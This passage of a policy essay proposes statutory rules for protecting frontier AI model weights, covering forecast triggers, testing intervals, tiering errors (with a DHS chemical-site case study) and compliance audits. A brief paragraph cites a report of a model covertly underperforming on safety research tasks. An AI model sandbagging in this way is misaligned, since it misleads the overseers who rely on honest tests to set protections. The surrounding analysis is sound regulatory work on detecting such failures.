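| Before training, on a forecast | Day 61, if the forecast is right | 0 | A wrong forecast leaves a gap or wastes money |
| On the result of a scheduled checkpoint test | Day 280 | 219 | The upgrade starts after the model is already dangerous |
| On a formal determination | Day 331 | 270 | The decision process adds to the delay |
| At release | Day 300 | 239 | The duty never begins if the developer keeps the model to itself |

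In this case, release is a better trigger than a determination only because of the assumed release date. If the company used the model internally for two years first, the weights could be exposed that whole time.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that most developers' policies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Although this is a sensible way to classify a model, it is a poor way to decide when to start building security for its weights. A statute can use a forecast to set when that work starts, and checkpoint tests to catch models that cross a threshold earlier than forecast.

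It then has to specify how likely the crossing must be before the protection is compulsory. The cost test used earlier can be adapted. If q is the chance that the developer already has a model above the threshold on a given date, the higher level is worth having on that date when:

q > C / (H × (p₁ − p₂))

C is the yearly cost, H is the harm from a theft and p₁ − p₂ is the reduction in risk. With the earlier figures of $500 million and 15 percentage points, and $33 billion of harm from a theft, the right side is about 10%. The developer should therefore have the protection in place by the first date when the forecast chance of a crossing reaches one in ten. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not would be too late.

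### Trigger points and forecasts in the EU Code

The Code already combines tests and forecasts. Signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. A signatory may define its trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the model's tools and permissions. It could test every 30 days, at each doubling of training compute and again before staff start using the model. If the results are worrying, it must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

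The Code does not set a minimum frequency. A signatory has to justify its trigger points in its framework, so the AI Office would have to argue that a sparse schedule was inadequate.

For each risk with defined tiers, the company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office receives this estimate with the unredacted framework, so it can ask whether the security work will be finished in time.

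The estimate matters because, under another measure, a signatory that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will "soon" be unacceptable must take appropriate steps before it proceeds. Its Security Goal must also take account of expected capabilities. These provisions give a company a reason to begin an upgrade before a model crosses the threshold. But the Code does not define "soon", and in the invented timeline a warning of less than 180 days would come too late. A binding rule should define "soon" by how long the upgrade takes.

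Signatories may base their estimates on forecasts made with other providers. A joint forecast could reveal a trend that no single company sees in its own models, but companies would be reluctant to show competitors their training plans. The AI Office or another neutral body could collect the estimates confidentially and share only the combined result.

It is unclear whether signatories have started making joint forecasts. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary of their July 17, 2026 meeting with the AI Office, lists post-market monitoring and "marginal-risk" clauses among the safety topics but does not mention joint forecasts. Other meetings may have covered them. The monitoring is still relevant because the Code asks signatories to use what they learn after release to improve their estimates.

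The marginal-risk clauses apply when a developer wants to advance its models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A security law should not let developers use such a clause to postpone a security upgrade, since a competitor's carelessness does not make a developer's own weights any harder to steal.

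### Developers' testing intervals and safety buffers

A safety buffer is a margin below the capability threshold. The developer acts when a model enters this margin, which leaves time to prepare before the model becomes dangerous.

| Policy | When the developer tests | Early warning | When safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every three months, and after a fourfold rise in effective compute | A buffer of sixfold growth in training effort | Before reaching the next level |
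| Anthropic, 2025 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better methods | The model must be sufficiently far below the threshold | Before deployment or storage, with interim measures if late |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus analyses of some individual models | Case-by-case argument | No general deadline |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before first external deployment, with smaller checks after post-training runs | Alert thresholds below each capability threshold | Before further development or deployment |
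| OpenAI, 2025 | During development and after deployment | Judgment that a model is approaching a threshold | Before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical |

Frequent testing can lead to rushed work. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving how they brought out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing. That probably made each test better, but a six-month interval on its own would suit a fast training run badly. The model in the invented timeline would have its first test on about day 180 and its upgrade on day 370, after 309 days of exposure. The policy reduced this problem by also requiring tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a trigger introduced in 2023 and kept in 2025. Combining frequent automated tests with occasional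 thorough ones, as in the Code, would be better than choosing between speed and quality.

A sixfold buffer also gives less warning than it may seem to. In a training run that uses compute at a steady rate, a model that crosses a threshold on day 61 has used a sixth of the threshold compute by about day 10. If an alarm on day 10 started the upgrade immediately, the developer would finish on day 190, leaving the weights exposed for 129 days after the crossing.

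The same buffer works much better when a developer measures it from its previous model. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, sixfold growth takes log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years, or about ten months, which would be enough time for a 180-day upgrade. The law should therefore require a developer to use tests of its existing models to plan security for the next one.

Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to warn that a model might cross a capability threshold before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from danger, the company may change that threshold. This is reasonable when the first setting was too cautious. A statute should require the developer to get the agency's approval for such a change, because otherwise the developer could change the threshold every time a model reached it.

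A law on weight security would need to adjust OpenAI's two deadlines for safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, systems at High must have adequate safeguards before deployment, while systems at Critical also need them during development. If a law used the High deadline for protection against theft, a model that could help novices make a pathogen might stay in the company for months without stronger security. OpenAI has sometimes acted earlier than its deadlines require. It says it added security controls in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold for biology.

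### How well developers can forecast danger

Anthropic's experience with its buffer is discouraging. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had used observations and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it expected it might need numerical predictions later. By July 2026, Anthropic still could not specify in much detail which future tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

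Forecasts of general progress have wide ranges too. Suppose a developer thinks that a threshold is at ten times its current effective compute, and that it will get there through better methods alone. It would cross the threshold in about 25 months if efficiency grew threefold a year, 15 months if sixfold, and 13 months if ninefold. All three rates are within the range of published estimates. If the developer needed 180 days for an upgrade, it would have to start in month 19, 9 or 7, respectively.

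Automated AI research shows how much this uncertainty can matter. One of the main reasons Thiergart and colleagues give for SL5 is that a company may come close to fully automating its research, and they aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. According to their March 2026 draft, OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive thought AI might be only one to two years away from building its next generation autonomously. If the shortest estimate is right, a company could need SL5 in 2027, before anyone can provide it.

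A developer also has a financial reason to forecast late. The agency can check for this by keeping each forecast and comparing it with what happened. If a developer's estimates are sound, its models should cross a threshold before the 10% date only about one time in ten. If three out of five models did so, which would happen by bad luck less than 1% of the time, the agency could set the dates itself.

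### SL5 takes longer to build than a model takes to train

Forecasts matter most for the highest security levels, because a company can't put them in place during a training run. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the 2026 standard, wants AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The buildings, chips and staff would have to be ready before then, and the standard's first draft concentrates on these slow parts. Its central argument is that "preserving optionality for SL5 by 2028/2029 requires starting now".

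Construction is one reason for the delay. The standard calls for rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against electronic leaks, and entrances with two sets of interlocking doors. It forbids windows unless safety codes require them. Much of this is difficult to add to a data center that is already operating.

Chips may take even longer. The standard requires AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run models, to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or has physical access to the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips do not fully meet that requirement. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of the protection. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to influence chipmakers while the hardware is still being designed.

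Staff are a third problem. The standard would let only people in its highest clearance class enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two would have to be present. A company would need time to vet enough people, and it is unclear whether private vetting is good enough against the strongest states.

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also argues for building the option of stronger security early. Nevo estimates that the United States is years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its national security depended on it tomorrow. The proposed sprint would build pilot facilities and then full-scale secure data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo responds to the worry about slowing AI down by arguing that having these tools does not by itself require anyone to use them.

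The objection is that a company might build the wrong facilities. The standard is version 0.1, and its authors expect to revise it significantly. They do not yet know whether network links between distant sites can be secured against attacks by states. If they can't, a company would have to use encrypted physical media for large transfers of weights between sites, and might be unable to train one model across several data centers. A company that spread its secure facilities around the country today could find that it should have built one large site.

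That uncertainty justifies delaying the details, but it is a weak reason to delay all the work. If a secure facility takes three years to build and SL5 takes another six months to activate, a developer that expects to need SL5 in January 2030 should start building by July 2026. A tight deadline can't shorten this lead time, but a legislature can require developers to choose suitable sites, ask chipmakers for the necessary features and begin vetting staff before it requires full SL5. Schedule B stops at OC4, but its developers would face some of the same delays because SL4 also needs special hardware and better-protected data centers.

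### Old checkpoints

When a test puts a model in a higher tier, the developer may have dozens of earlier checkpoints on its servers. In the invented timeline, the test on day 90 shows only that the model crossed the threshold sometime after the test on day 60, not that it crossed on day 61. The simplest rule is to apply the higher tier to every checkpoint saved after the last test that placed the model below the threshold. The developer could test individual checkpoints if it wanted to return them to the lower tier.

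The Code requires security until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A statute should keep the deletion option, because deletion is an easy way to reduce the number of files that need protection. It should also cover fine-tuned and compressed copies. Under the limit of one megabyte per second described earlier, a thief could copy a version compressed to a quarter of a terabyte in less than three days, instead of the eleven needed for the uncompressed weights.

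Old models need new tests as methods and tools improve, because unchanged model weights that were harmless in 2026 might become dangerous by 2028. The developer could retest one representative version of each old model every year and delete the models it no longer needs.

### Copies held by cloud partners

Developers often run models on other companies' computers. If the duty covers only weights in the developer's possession, a cloud partner could keep the same weights under weaker protection. The statute should apply the security level to the weights wherever they are held, forbid the developer from sending them anywhere that does not meet it, and require the partner itself to meet it.

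Meeting the deadline is harder when several companies hold the weights. If a developer and five partners each have an independent 95% chance of finishing an upgrade on time, the chance that all six do is about 74% (0.95^6). A developer that expects a model to reach a higher tier should therefore limit the number of copies in advance. A partner that will miss the deadline can delete its copy much faster than it can upgrade its data center. The developer should have to tell partners about an unfavorable test result within a day or two, without waiting for the agency to confirm the tier.

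### Grace periods

A grace period of 180 days after a determination would give developers enough time to upgrade, but it would make most of the exposure in the timeline legal. It would also remove the reason to plan ahead, because a developer that had prepared early would get no advantage over one that had not.

Developers need time to comply when the law first takes effect, since they could not have prepared for a requirement that did not exist. The grace period should start when the agency publishes the threshold and its security level. All developers would then have the same deadline, and a model that crossed the threshold after the deadline would get no extra time. The agency should use the same approach when it tightens the definition of an attacker class.

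Some models will unexpectedly cross a threshold. The statute could give their developers time for the full upgrade but require them to take the weights offline within a few days. Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could serve as "emergency" secure sites for models that turn out to be critical after training. If such sites existed, the developer could keep using the model there during the upgrade.

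These choices could go into the statute as follows:

> (a) Before it begins a training run of more than 10^25 operations, and every six months afterwards, a developer shall estimate when it will first have a model in each higher tier.
>
> (b) The developer shall have the protection for a tier in place by the first date on which the chance of having a model in that tier is at least 10%.
>
> (c) The developer shall test a checkpoint at least every 30 days during training, before internal use begins, and after any change in training, tools or computing power that could materially increase the model's abilities.
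>
> (d) If a test places a model in a higher tier, that tier applies to every copy saved since the last test that placed the model lower. If the required protection is not in place, the developer shall take those copies offline within five days.
>
> (e) Anyone who stores a copy of the weights shall protect it at the level its tier requires.

Paragraph (d) is the most disruptive, because a developer might have to withdraw a model that customers are already using. An agency could allow continued use for a limited time if an interruption would itself endanger people, for example in a hospital. Commercial losses alone should not justify continued use, since avoiding them is the developer's main reason to have the protection ready on time.

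## Preventing and correcting wrong tiers

Appeals correct only tiers that are too high, because developers have a good reason to contest them. A developer whose model is in too low a tier saves money, and the people a theft of the weights would endanger usually don't know the tier is wrong. A statute therefore needs other ways to find models placed too low.

Under-tiering a model, or placing it below the tier its real capabilities call for, leaves its weights too easy to steal. Over-tiering makes the developer pay for protection the model doesn't need.

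### How models end up in the wrong tier

Testers can easily put a model in too low a tier if they don't elicit its full capabilities. In the earlier example, a model that broke into a server on 5% of single attempts had a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have put it in too low a tier.

Testers can also work hard on measuring the wrong skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. The failures concerned the model's behavior, not its dangerous skills, but a capability test made up of short tasks would likewise miss skills that appear only in longer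 ones.

A model may also perform below its real ability during a test. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

The developer's incentive not to find danger can distort test results without any fraud. A company will look for flaws in the test and run it again after an unwelcome result, but will probably stop after a welcome one. If a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, the model has a 20% chance of passing a single run. If the developer may run the test up to three times and report only the most favorable result, and the runs are independent, that chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). The law should therefore require developers to report every run.

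Placing a model in too high a tier often starts with a false alarm, such as a high score on a test that turns out to be too easy. Officials' caution adds to the problem, because an official who places a model too low may have to explain to Congress why it was stolen, while someone else pays for a tier that is too high and the waste may never become clear. The agency can also make mistakes in its own data or software, as US officials did when they sorted chemical plants by risk.

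### A theft is permanent, but a tier is not

The agency can lower a tier that is too high as soon as it discovers the mistake, but it can't recover stolen weights, so it should lean toward the higher tier when in doubt.

When a model's tier is in doubt, the higher tier is not always the right choice, because over-tiering can do permanent harm too. A start-up that spends its last $50 million on a secure facility may go bankrupt before it receives a refund. Over-tiering can even weaken security. Few people know how to run a facility that can keep out a leading intelligence agency, and if half the models they protect don't need that level of security, they have less time for the models that do.

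### How much doubt justifies the higher level

The cost test used earlier to set the deadline for protection can also be used to weigh the two errors against each other. As before, C is the extra yearly cost of the higher level and H is the harm from a theft. Here p is the chance, judged from test results, that the model is over the threshold, and d is how much the higher level reduces the yearly chance of theft.

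The developer pays C whether or not the model is dangerous. The extra protection prevents harm only if the model is over the threshold and the higher level stops a theft that would otherwise have succeeded. The expected harm it prevents in a year is therefore p × d × H, and the law should require the higher level when:

p × d × H > C

Dividing both sides by d × H gives the cut-off for p:

p > C / (d × H)

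With invented values of d = 0.05, H = $50 billion and C = $300 million, the cut-off is $300 million / (0.05 × $50 billion) = 0.12, so a 12% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify the higher level.

An agency that follows this rule will often assign models a higher tier than they need. If it gives 20 models the higher tier, and each has a 30% chance of being over the threshold, about 14 will not need it. Legislators should expect this, or they may take those 14 as proof that the agency is incompetent.

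The rule's weakness is that nobody can measure H well. With the other values unchanged, the cut-off is 60% if H is $10 billion and 5% if H is $120 billion. An official who chose H separately for each model could justify almost any tier. The agency should therefore set d, H and C for each capability by regulation, before it knows which models they will affect.

### A model can pass its test and still need the higher tier

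Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 models like the one under test are over the threshold, and that the test gives a false alarm for 10% of the 700 harmless ones. The table shows what would happen to these models under a better and a worse test.

| | Test catches 80% of dangerous models | Test catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that the test catches | 240 | 180 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 60 | 120 |
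| Harmless models that pass | 630 | 630 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 60 / 690 ≈ 0.09 | 120 / 750 = 0.16 |

With a cut-off of 0.12, a model that passes the better test can stay in the lower tier, but a model that passes the worse test needs the higher tier, even though both have passed. At these values, a test has to catch at least 71% of dangerous models before a pass can justify keeping a model in the lower tier.

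If a model only has to pass a test to qualify for the lower tier, a developer can save money by using a weak test. The developer loses this incentive if the law also takes into account how many dangerous models the test would miss, because a weak test then won't help it get the lower tier.

The agency then needs to know each test's catch rate. It could take models that it knows have the capability, train them to hide it, and count how often testers find it. Twenty models would be too few. If testers found the capability in 16 of them, the estimate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish the two tests in the table.

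The result also depends on the starting figure of 30%. If only 10% of similar models were dangerous, a pass on the worse test would leave about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, low enough for the lower tier. If half were dangerous, even a pass on the better test would leave an 18% chance. The agency should set the starting figure, based on what it has found in models with similar general ability, because a developer would always argue for a low one.

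### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the relevant tests, so Anthropic decided to prepare the stronger protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary.

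Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of those tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, and it noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. It activated the safeguards while it continued testing, and kept the option to return to ASL-2 if the model proved to be below the threshold.

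The precaution had limits, as Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level up, ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, tested in the same period, improved less and did not come near the level of concern. A statute could copy this approach by allowing doubt to justify raising a model only one tier at a time and requiring separate evidence for each further step.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It applied stronger security to Astra in August 2026 as a similar precaution.

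Later evidence did not settle whether Anthropic's precaution had been necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic still placed its models in a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk. Results from the Active Site trial, which tested models from the same period as Opus 4, left about a 13% chance that AI had more than doubled novices' success. That is just above the invented 12% cut-off, so under the rule the precaution would have been reasonable even if Opus 4 was harmless.

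Anthropic later found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost, which favors applying the higher tier again when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out. But it also found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. An agency should therefore publish whether it assigned a tier because it found a capability or because it could not rule one out. Otherwise, outsiders may think a precautionary tier means the agency has proof of danger, and trust it less when no proof appears.

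### How hundreds of chemical sites got the wrong tier

The US government has already made mistakes of this kind on a large scale. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began running the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program that sorted high-risk chemical sites into four tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that by January 2013 DHS had reviewed information from about 40,000 sites and given about 3,500 of them a final tier. About 90% of those sites were in the program because someone might steal or divert their chemicals, so the comparison with model weights is fairly close. Congress let the program's authority lapse in July 2023.

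DHS used computer models to estimate the harm an attack could do, and the model for chemical releases contained incorrect data about high-risk chemicals. When officials corrected the error in June 2011, about 250 sites moved to a lower tier, and about 100 of those later left the program. The error had put these sites in tiers that were too high, so some companies may have paid for security they didn't need.

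A House committee staff memo, partly reproduced in MTSA News' *Information on Problems with CFATS Program, Care of Chemical Facility Security News* (2012), counts 600 improperly tiered sites. Of these, 148 moved to a lower tier and 99 left the program, which together roughly match GAO's 250. Another 175 kept their tier but got lower risk ratings for their chemicals, and 41 cases were still open. The 600 therefore probably includes many sites whose rating errors did not change their tier.

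In October 2012 officials disclosed a second defect. The model had left out population density for about 150 sites outside the continental United States, in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. This could put a site in too low a tier, because the model would not count the people living nearby. Officials first expected up to 11 sites to change tier, but then found that the defect affected only about two and did not expect their tiers to change.

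### The first error took more than a year to reach the top

Staff saw signs of the first error in May 2010. According to the committee memo, officials consciously chose to tell no one. Rand Beers, the under secretary responsible for the program, gave a milder account under oath in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Evaluating Internal Operation and Implementation of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2012). He said the staff thought they had fixed the problem and told more senior officials, but not him. According to GAO, contractors alerted the program's managers in February 2011. The accounts agree that the error was not corrected until June 2011, the month Beers learned of it. When he testified about the program to the same subcommittee in March 2011, he did not know that any sites were in the wrong tier.

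The delay mostly cost companies money. The same delay with an under-tiered AI model would leave the weights exposed for 13 months. At d = 0.05 a year, that would add more than five percentage points to the chance of theft.

According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2013), the program's employees believed that managers suppressed their opinions or retaliated against them. The inspectors could not substantiate any such claim, but they concluded that the working environment encouraged the belief, which could by itself discourage staff from reporting errors. The same audit found the department's response to the tiering errors ineffective and warned that tiers might still be wrong, according to its headings as given in Chemical Facility Security News (2013).

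### Nobody checked the sites that seemed safe

A site that held toxic chemicals had to report how far a dangerous cloud could spread. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated from a random sample of these reports that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 sites, or 44%, had given the wrong distance. In one example, a site reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was 2.4 miles, a radius that covers about seven times the area. At least 1,200 of the sites reported too short a distance, according to ISHN, a safety industry magazine.

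DHS did not verify the figures from sites it did not classify as high-risk for a toxic release. A site that understated its distance could therefore avoid both the higher tier and the check that would have exposed the mistake. An AI agency would repeat this error if it examined only the models that developers reported as dangerous. It also needs to retest models in the lowest tier. It can do this more easily than DHS could, because there are far fewer frontier models than chemical sites.

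GAO also criticized the department for treating every site as equally vulnerable. Officials had ignored what companies reported about their own security because the companies tended to overstate or understate it. Tiers for model weights should leave out existing security. The tier determines how much security a model needs, so a developer should not get a lower one because it is already well protected. GAO's criticism that officials were unknowingly using five-year-old threat data for some sites applies more directly. Schedule B depends on what attackers can do, so outdated information about them would make its security levels wrong for every model.

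### A better method moved half the sites

DHS eventually fixed much of this. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), it began to verify what sites reported and revised its method to address GAO's earlier recommendations and most of the findings of an outside peer review. HSToday reports that DHS also started calculating the risk of a toxic release itself instead of relying on the sites.

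Under the new method, 51% of sites in a sample of 8,000 new filings moved to a different tier and 35% stayed where they were, according to official figures in Chemical Facility Security News (2017). Another 5% entered the program and 5% left it, and the figures do not account for the remaining 4%. These results show how much a tier can depend on the method. They do not prove that half the old tiers were wrong, because some sites may have changed their chemicals and the new method may have had errors of its own. An AI agency should have outside experts review its method before it assigns any tiers, because a correction at that stage affects nobody's building plans.

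### Provisional tiers

DHS gave each high-risk site a preliminary tier based on a first questionnaire and a final tier after a fuller assessment. The draft procedure for AI models similarly applies the higher of the two proposed tiers until the agency decides. It also needs a rule for cases in which the agency still cannot tell which tier is right at the end of its 30 days.

In those cases the agency should assign the higher tier provisionally, for six months. Each time it renews the tier, it should have to run a new test and give written reasons. The developer would gain by delaying the tests if the tier expired automatically, and officials would have no reason to finish them if it continued automatically. Anthropic's experience suggests that some models would stay in a provisional tier for a year or more.

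A model in the lower tier can still warrant some of the higher level's cheaper measures. Suppose a lower rate limit on copying and a second approval for access cost $20 million a year and cut the chance of theft by one percentage point. With H still at $50 billion, they are worth having once p exceeds 4%. The model that passed the better test, with a 9% chance of being dangerous, should therefore have them while staying in the lower tier. The remaining measures would cost another $280 million a year and cut the chance of theft by four more points, so they are worth adding once p exceeds 14%. The model that passed the worse test, with a 16% chance of being dangerous, still needs the full higher level.

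### Who has to prove what

Under Schedule A, the developer must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the threshold. This is roughly a 5% cut-off, stricter than the 12% in the example. With the same d and C, a 5% cut-off makes sense only if H is at least $120 billion. That standard may be reasonable for capabilities that could cause a pandemic, but it is probably too strict for some cyber capabilities, so the legislature could let the agency set a different standard of proof for each capability.

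A developer that wants to move to a lower tier should need stronger evidence than one that never had the higher tier. It has already paid for the building and the special hardware, so moving down would save it much less than never moving up would have. If continuing to run them costs $100 million a year, the cut-off falls from 12% to 4%. This may seem unfair to a developer that accepted the higher tier early, but a refund or tax credit for unnecessary construction would be a safer way to compensate it than weaker security.

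Officials should also have to justify each decision to raise a tier by including the agency's estimate of p and the evidence for it. An official who regularly imposed the higher tier when the estimate was 2% would then be easy to identify, and the appeal panel would have a specific number to examine.

### Second opinions

A second test can clear a model that a single weak test cannot. Suppose two testers each catch 60% of dangerous models and give false alarms for 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Of the 300 dangerous models in the earlier example, 48 would pass both tests, as would 567 of the 700 harmless ones. A model that passed both would have a 48 / 615, or about 8%, chance of being dangerous, which is below the cut-off.

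If the second tester uses the same questions and tools as the first, it will probably miss the same models, and the chance will stay close to 16%. The agency should therefore choose a second tester that works differently. If the first ran automated tests, for example, the second could use experts who work with the model for several days.

When the testers disagree, the higher tier should apply. With these figures, a model that passes one test and fails the other has about a 53% chance of being dangerous. This rule causes more false alarms, because 19% of harmless models would fail at least one of the two tests. The agency can save time and money by ordering a second opinion only when the first result leaves p near or above the cut-off.

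### Protecting people who report a wrong tier

The people who ran the tests are the most likely to notice a wrong tier. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report that their company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An evaluator may have a more modest concern, such as a test that gave the model too little time. A linking rule should also protect evaluators who report such concerns, because the mistake is easiest to correct before anyone can prove that it is dangerous.

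The chemical case shows that whistleblower protection has to cover officials and contractors as well as company staff. The error was in the government's own software, and contractors raised it with managers. Congress added whistleblower protections to the chemical program in 2014. An AI law could also require the agency to send every report of a possible wrong tier to its head and inspector general within a few days. Staff who thought they had fixed a problem, as Beers described, could then not decide on their own to tell nobody else.

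### Scheduled reviews

The agency should review every tier once a year, and sooner if someone finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities. If it discovers an error in a test, it should recheck every decision that relied on that test and tell all the affected developers. If a recheck points to a higher tier, the change should take effect immediately, but the agency should confirm the result before lowering a tier.

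Developers should also be able to ask for a review. DHS could change a site's tier after the site filed a revised questionnaire, and many companies reduced their risk in response to the program's rules. According to Beers, about 1,600 sites got rid of all their listed chemicals, and another 700 cut their stocks enough to leave the program. Some of that risk may only have moved to other sites. The earlier proposal to lower a model's tier after its developer removes a dangerous ability avoids that problem if the developer also deletes the old weights.

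### When anyone can download the same capability

The EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a freely available one fits the decision rule, because H is only the harm the theft adds. If free models already make 90% of the harm possible, H falls from $50 billion to $5 billion. Even if the model is certainly over the threshold, the higher level then prevents only $250 million of expected harm a year, less than its $300 million cost.

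This comparison has to use the models available today, not the 2023 models in Schedule A, because it should show whether protecting this set of weights still prevents anyone from gaining capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

As with the Code's exemption, the agency should compare the models on the dangerous capability itself and lower the tier only for that capability. If anyone can download a model that helps novices make known pathogens, that capability may no longer require SL3 for a developer's model, but the model still needs SL4 if it can also automate AI research.

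This rule creates a loophole, because a developer could avoid the cost of SL3 by publishing the weights. The EU's Code of Practice permits this, since its security duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. A statute could instead treat publication as a failure to protect the weights, but that would in effect ban open release of any model above a threshold. Such a ban is a much larger decision than a storage requirement, and a legislature should debate it openly instead of imposing it through a definition.

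The rules for changing a tier could read:

> (a) If the evidence does not settle whether a model has a capability in Schedule A, the agency shall assign the higher tier for six months. It may renew that tier only after a new test and with written reasons.
>
> (b) The developer shall report every test it has run for the capability, including unfinished tests.
>
> (c) If a single test cannot clear a model, the agency may order a second test by a different method. If the results conflict, the higher tier applies.
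>
> (d) No developer, verifier or agency may punish a person for reporting in good faith that a tier may be wrong.
>
> (e) The agency shall review each tier every year. If it finds an error in a test, it shall within 30 days recheck every tier that relied on that test.
>
> (f) The agency may lower the tier for a capability if it finds that anyone can download a model with at least the same capability.

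Paragraph (e) would be hard to meet if an error affected a laboratory trial, because repeating a trial takes months. The agency could then treat the affected tiers as provisional under (a), which would keep the weights at the higher level until the agency had a new result.

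## Checking compliance and handling a level that cannot be met

A model can be in the right tier and still have weak protection. Under Schedule B, the developer of a model that helps novices make known biological weapons must stop attackers up to class OC3. An inspector cannot observe an attack by every criminal group in that range, so they have to judge the protection from indirect evidence.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
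|---|---|---|
| Control audit | The required controls exist and staff use them | Weaknesses that no control on the list covers |
| Attack by hired testers | A way to reach the weights, if the testers find one | Routes the testers lack the skill or the legal right to try |
| Continuous monitoring | Unusual access to the weights, perhaps in time to stop a slow theft | Attackers who avoid the monitoring or switch it off |

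### Auditing the controls

In October 2024 Anthropic described planned security measures that an inspector could check one by one. For example, employees' computers would run only approved software, and specialists would regularly sweep the offices for hidden surveillance devices. An inspector could test the software rule by trying to run an unapproved program on a dozen randomly chosen laptops.

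Checking a sample of access records can miss violations. If an inspector checks 100 out of 10,000 recorded accesses to the weights and finds a second person's approval for each, up to 3% of the total, or about 300 accesses, could still lack that approval (at 95% confidence), and a thief needs only one access to steal the weights. Software can check all 10,000 records, but not accesses that the system never recorded.

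An audit also depends on knowing where the weights are. RAND gives a forgotten copy as an example of a gap that good encryption elsewhere can't fix. Such a copy would not be on the developer's inventory, so the inspector should search the company's storage for very large files instead of relying on that list. Even a perfect audit shows only that the developer has the controls, not that they would stop an OC3 group.

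### Hiring attackers

RAND's attacker classes can serve as test specifications. To check SL3, an agency could hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and $1 million, and let some of them start with an employee's access.

The site fails if the testers reach the weights, but it may still be vulnerable if they don't. Suppose each attack of this kind independently has the same chance of success, s. The chance that n attacks all fail is then (1 − s)^n, so n failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of s above 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

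| Failed attacks | Highest success rate still plausible | Cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $1 million |
| 5 | 45% | $5 million |
| 10 | 26% | $10 million |
| 20 | 14% | $20 million |
| 60 | 5% | $60 million |

Nobody will run 60 full attacks on every site. Testers can learn more for the money by testing each layer of defense separately. Showing that a full attack succeeds no more than 4% of the time takes 74 failed attacks in a row. If a site has two layers, 14 failures in a row against each would show that neither lets through more than 20% of attackers, and 20% of 20% is 4%. Each of these tests is much smaller than a full attack because the testers start partway in. But the calculation works only if the layers fail independently, and one stolen administrator's password might open both.

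Hired testers also can't legally extort an employee or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test, restrictions that real attackers ignore. At SL4, testers would have to imitate an attacker with 100 people, a year and the resources of a state. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials, because commercial testers can't reproduce advanced state techniques. Without tests like these, an inspector can check that a site has SL4 controls but has little direct evidence that they would work. But the agencies may hesitate to use their best secret methods on a company that could then discover them.

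### Monitoring, and why a clean record proves little

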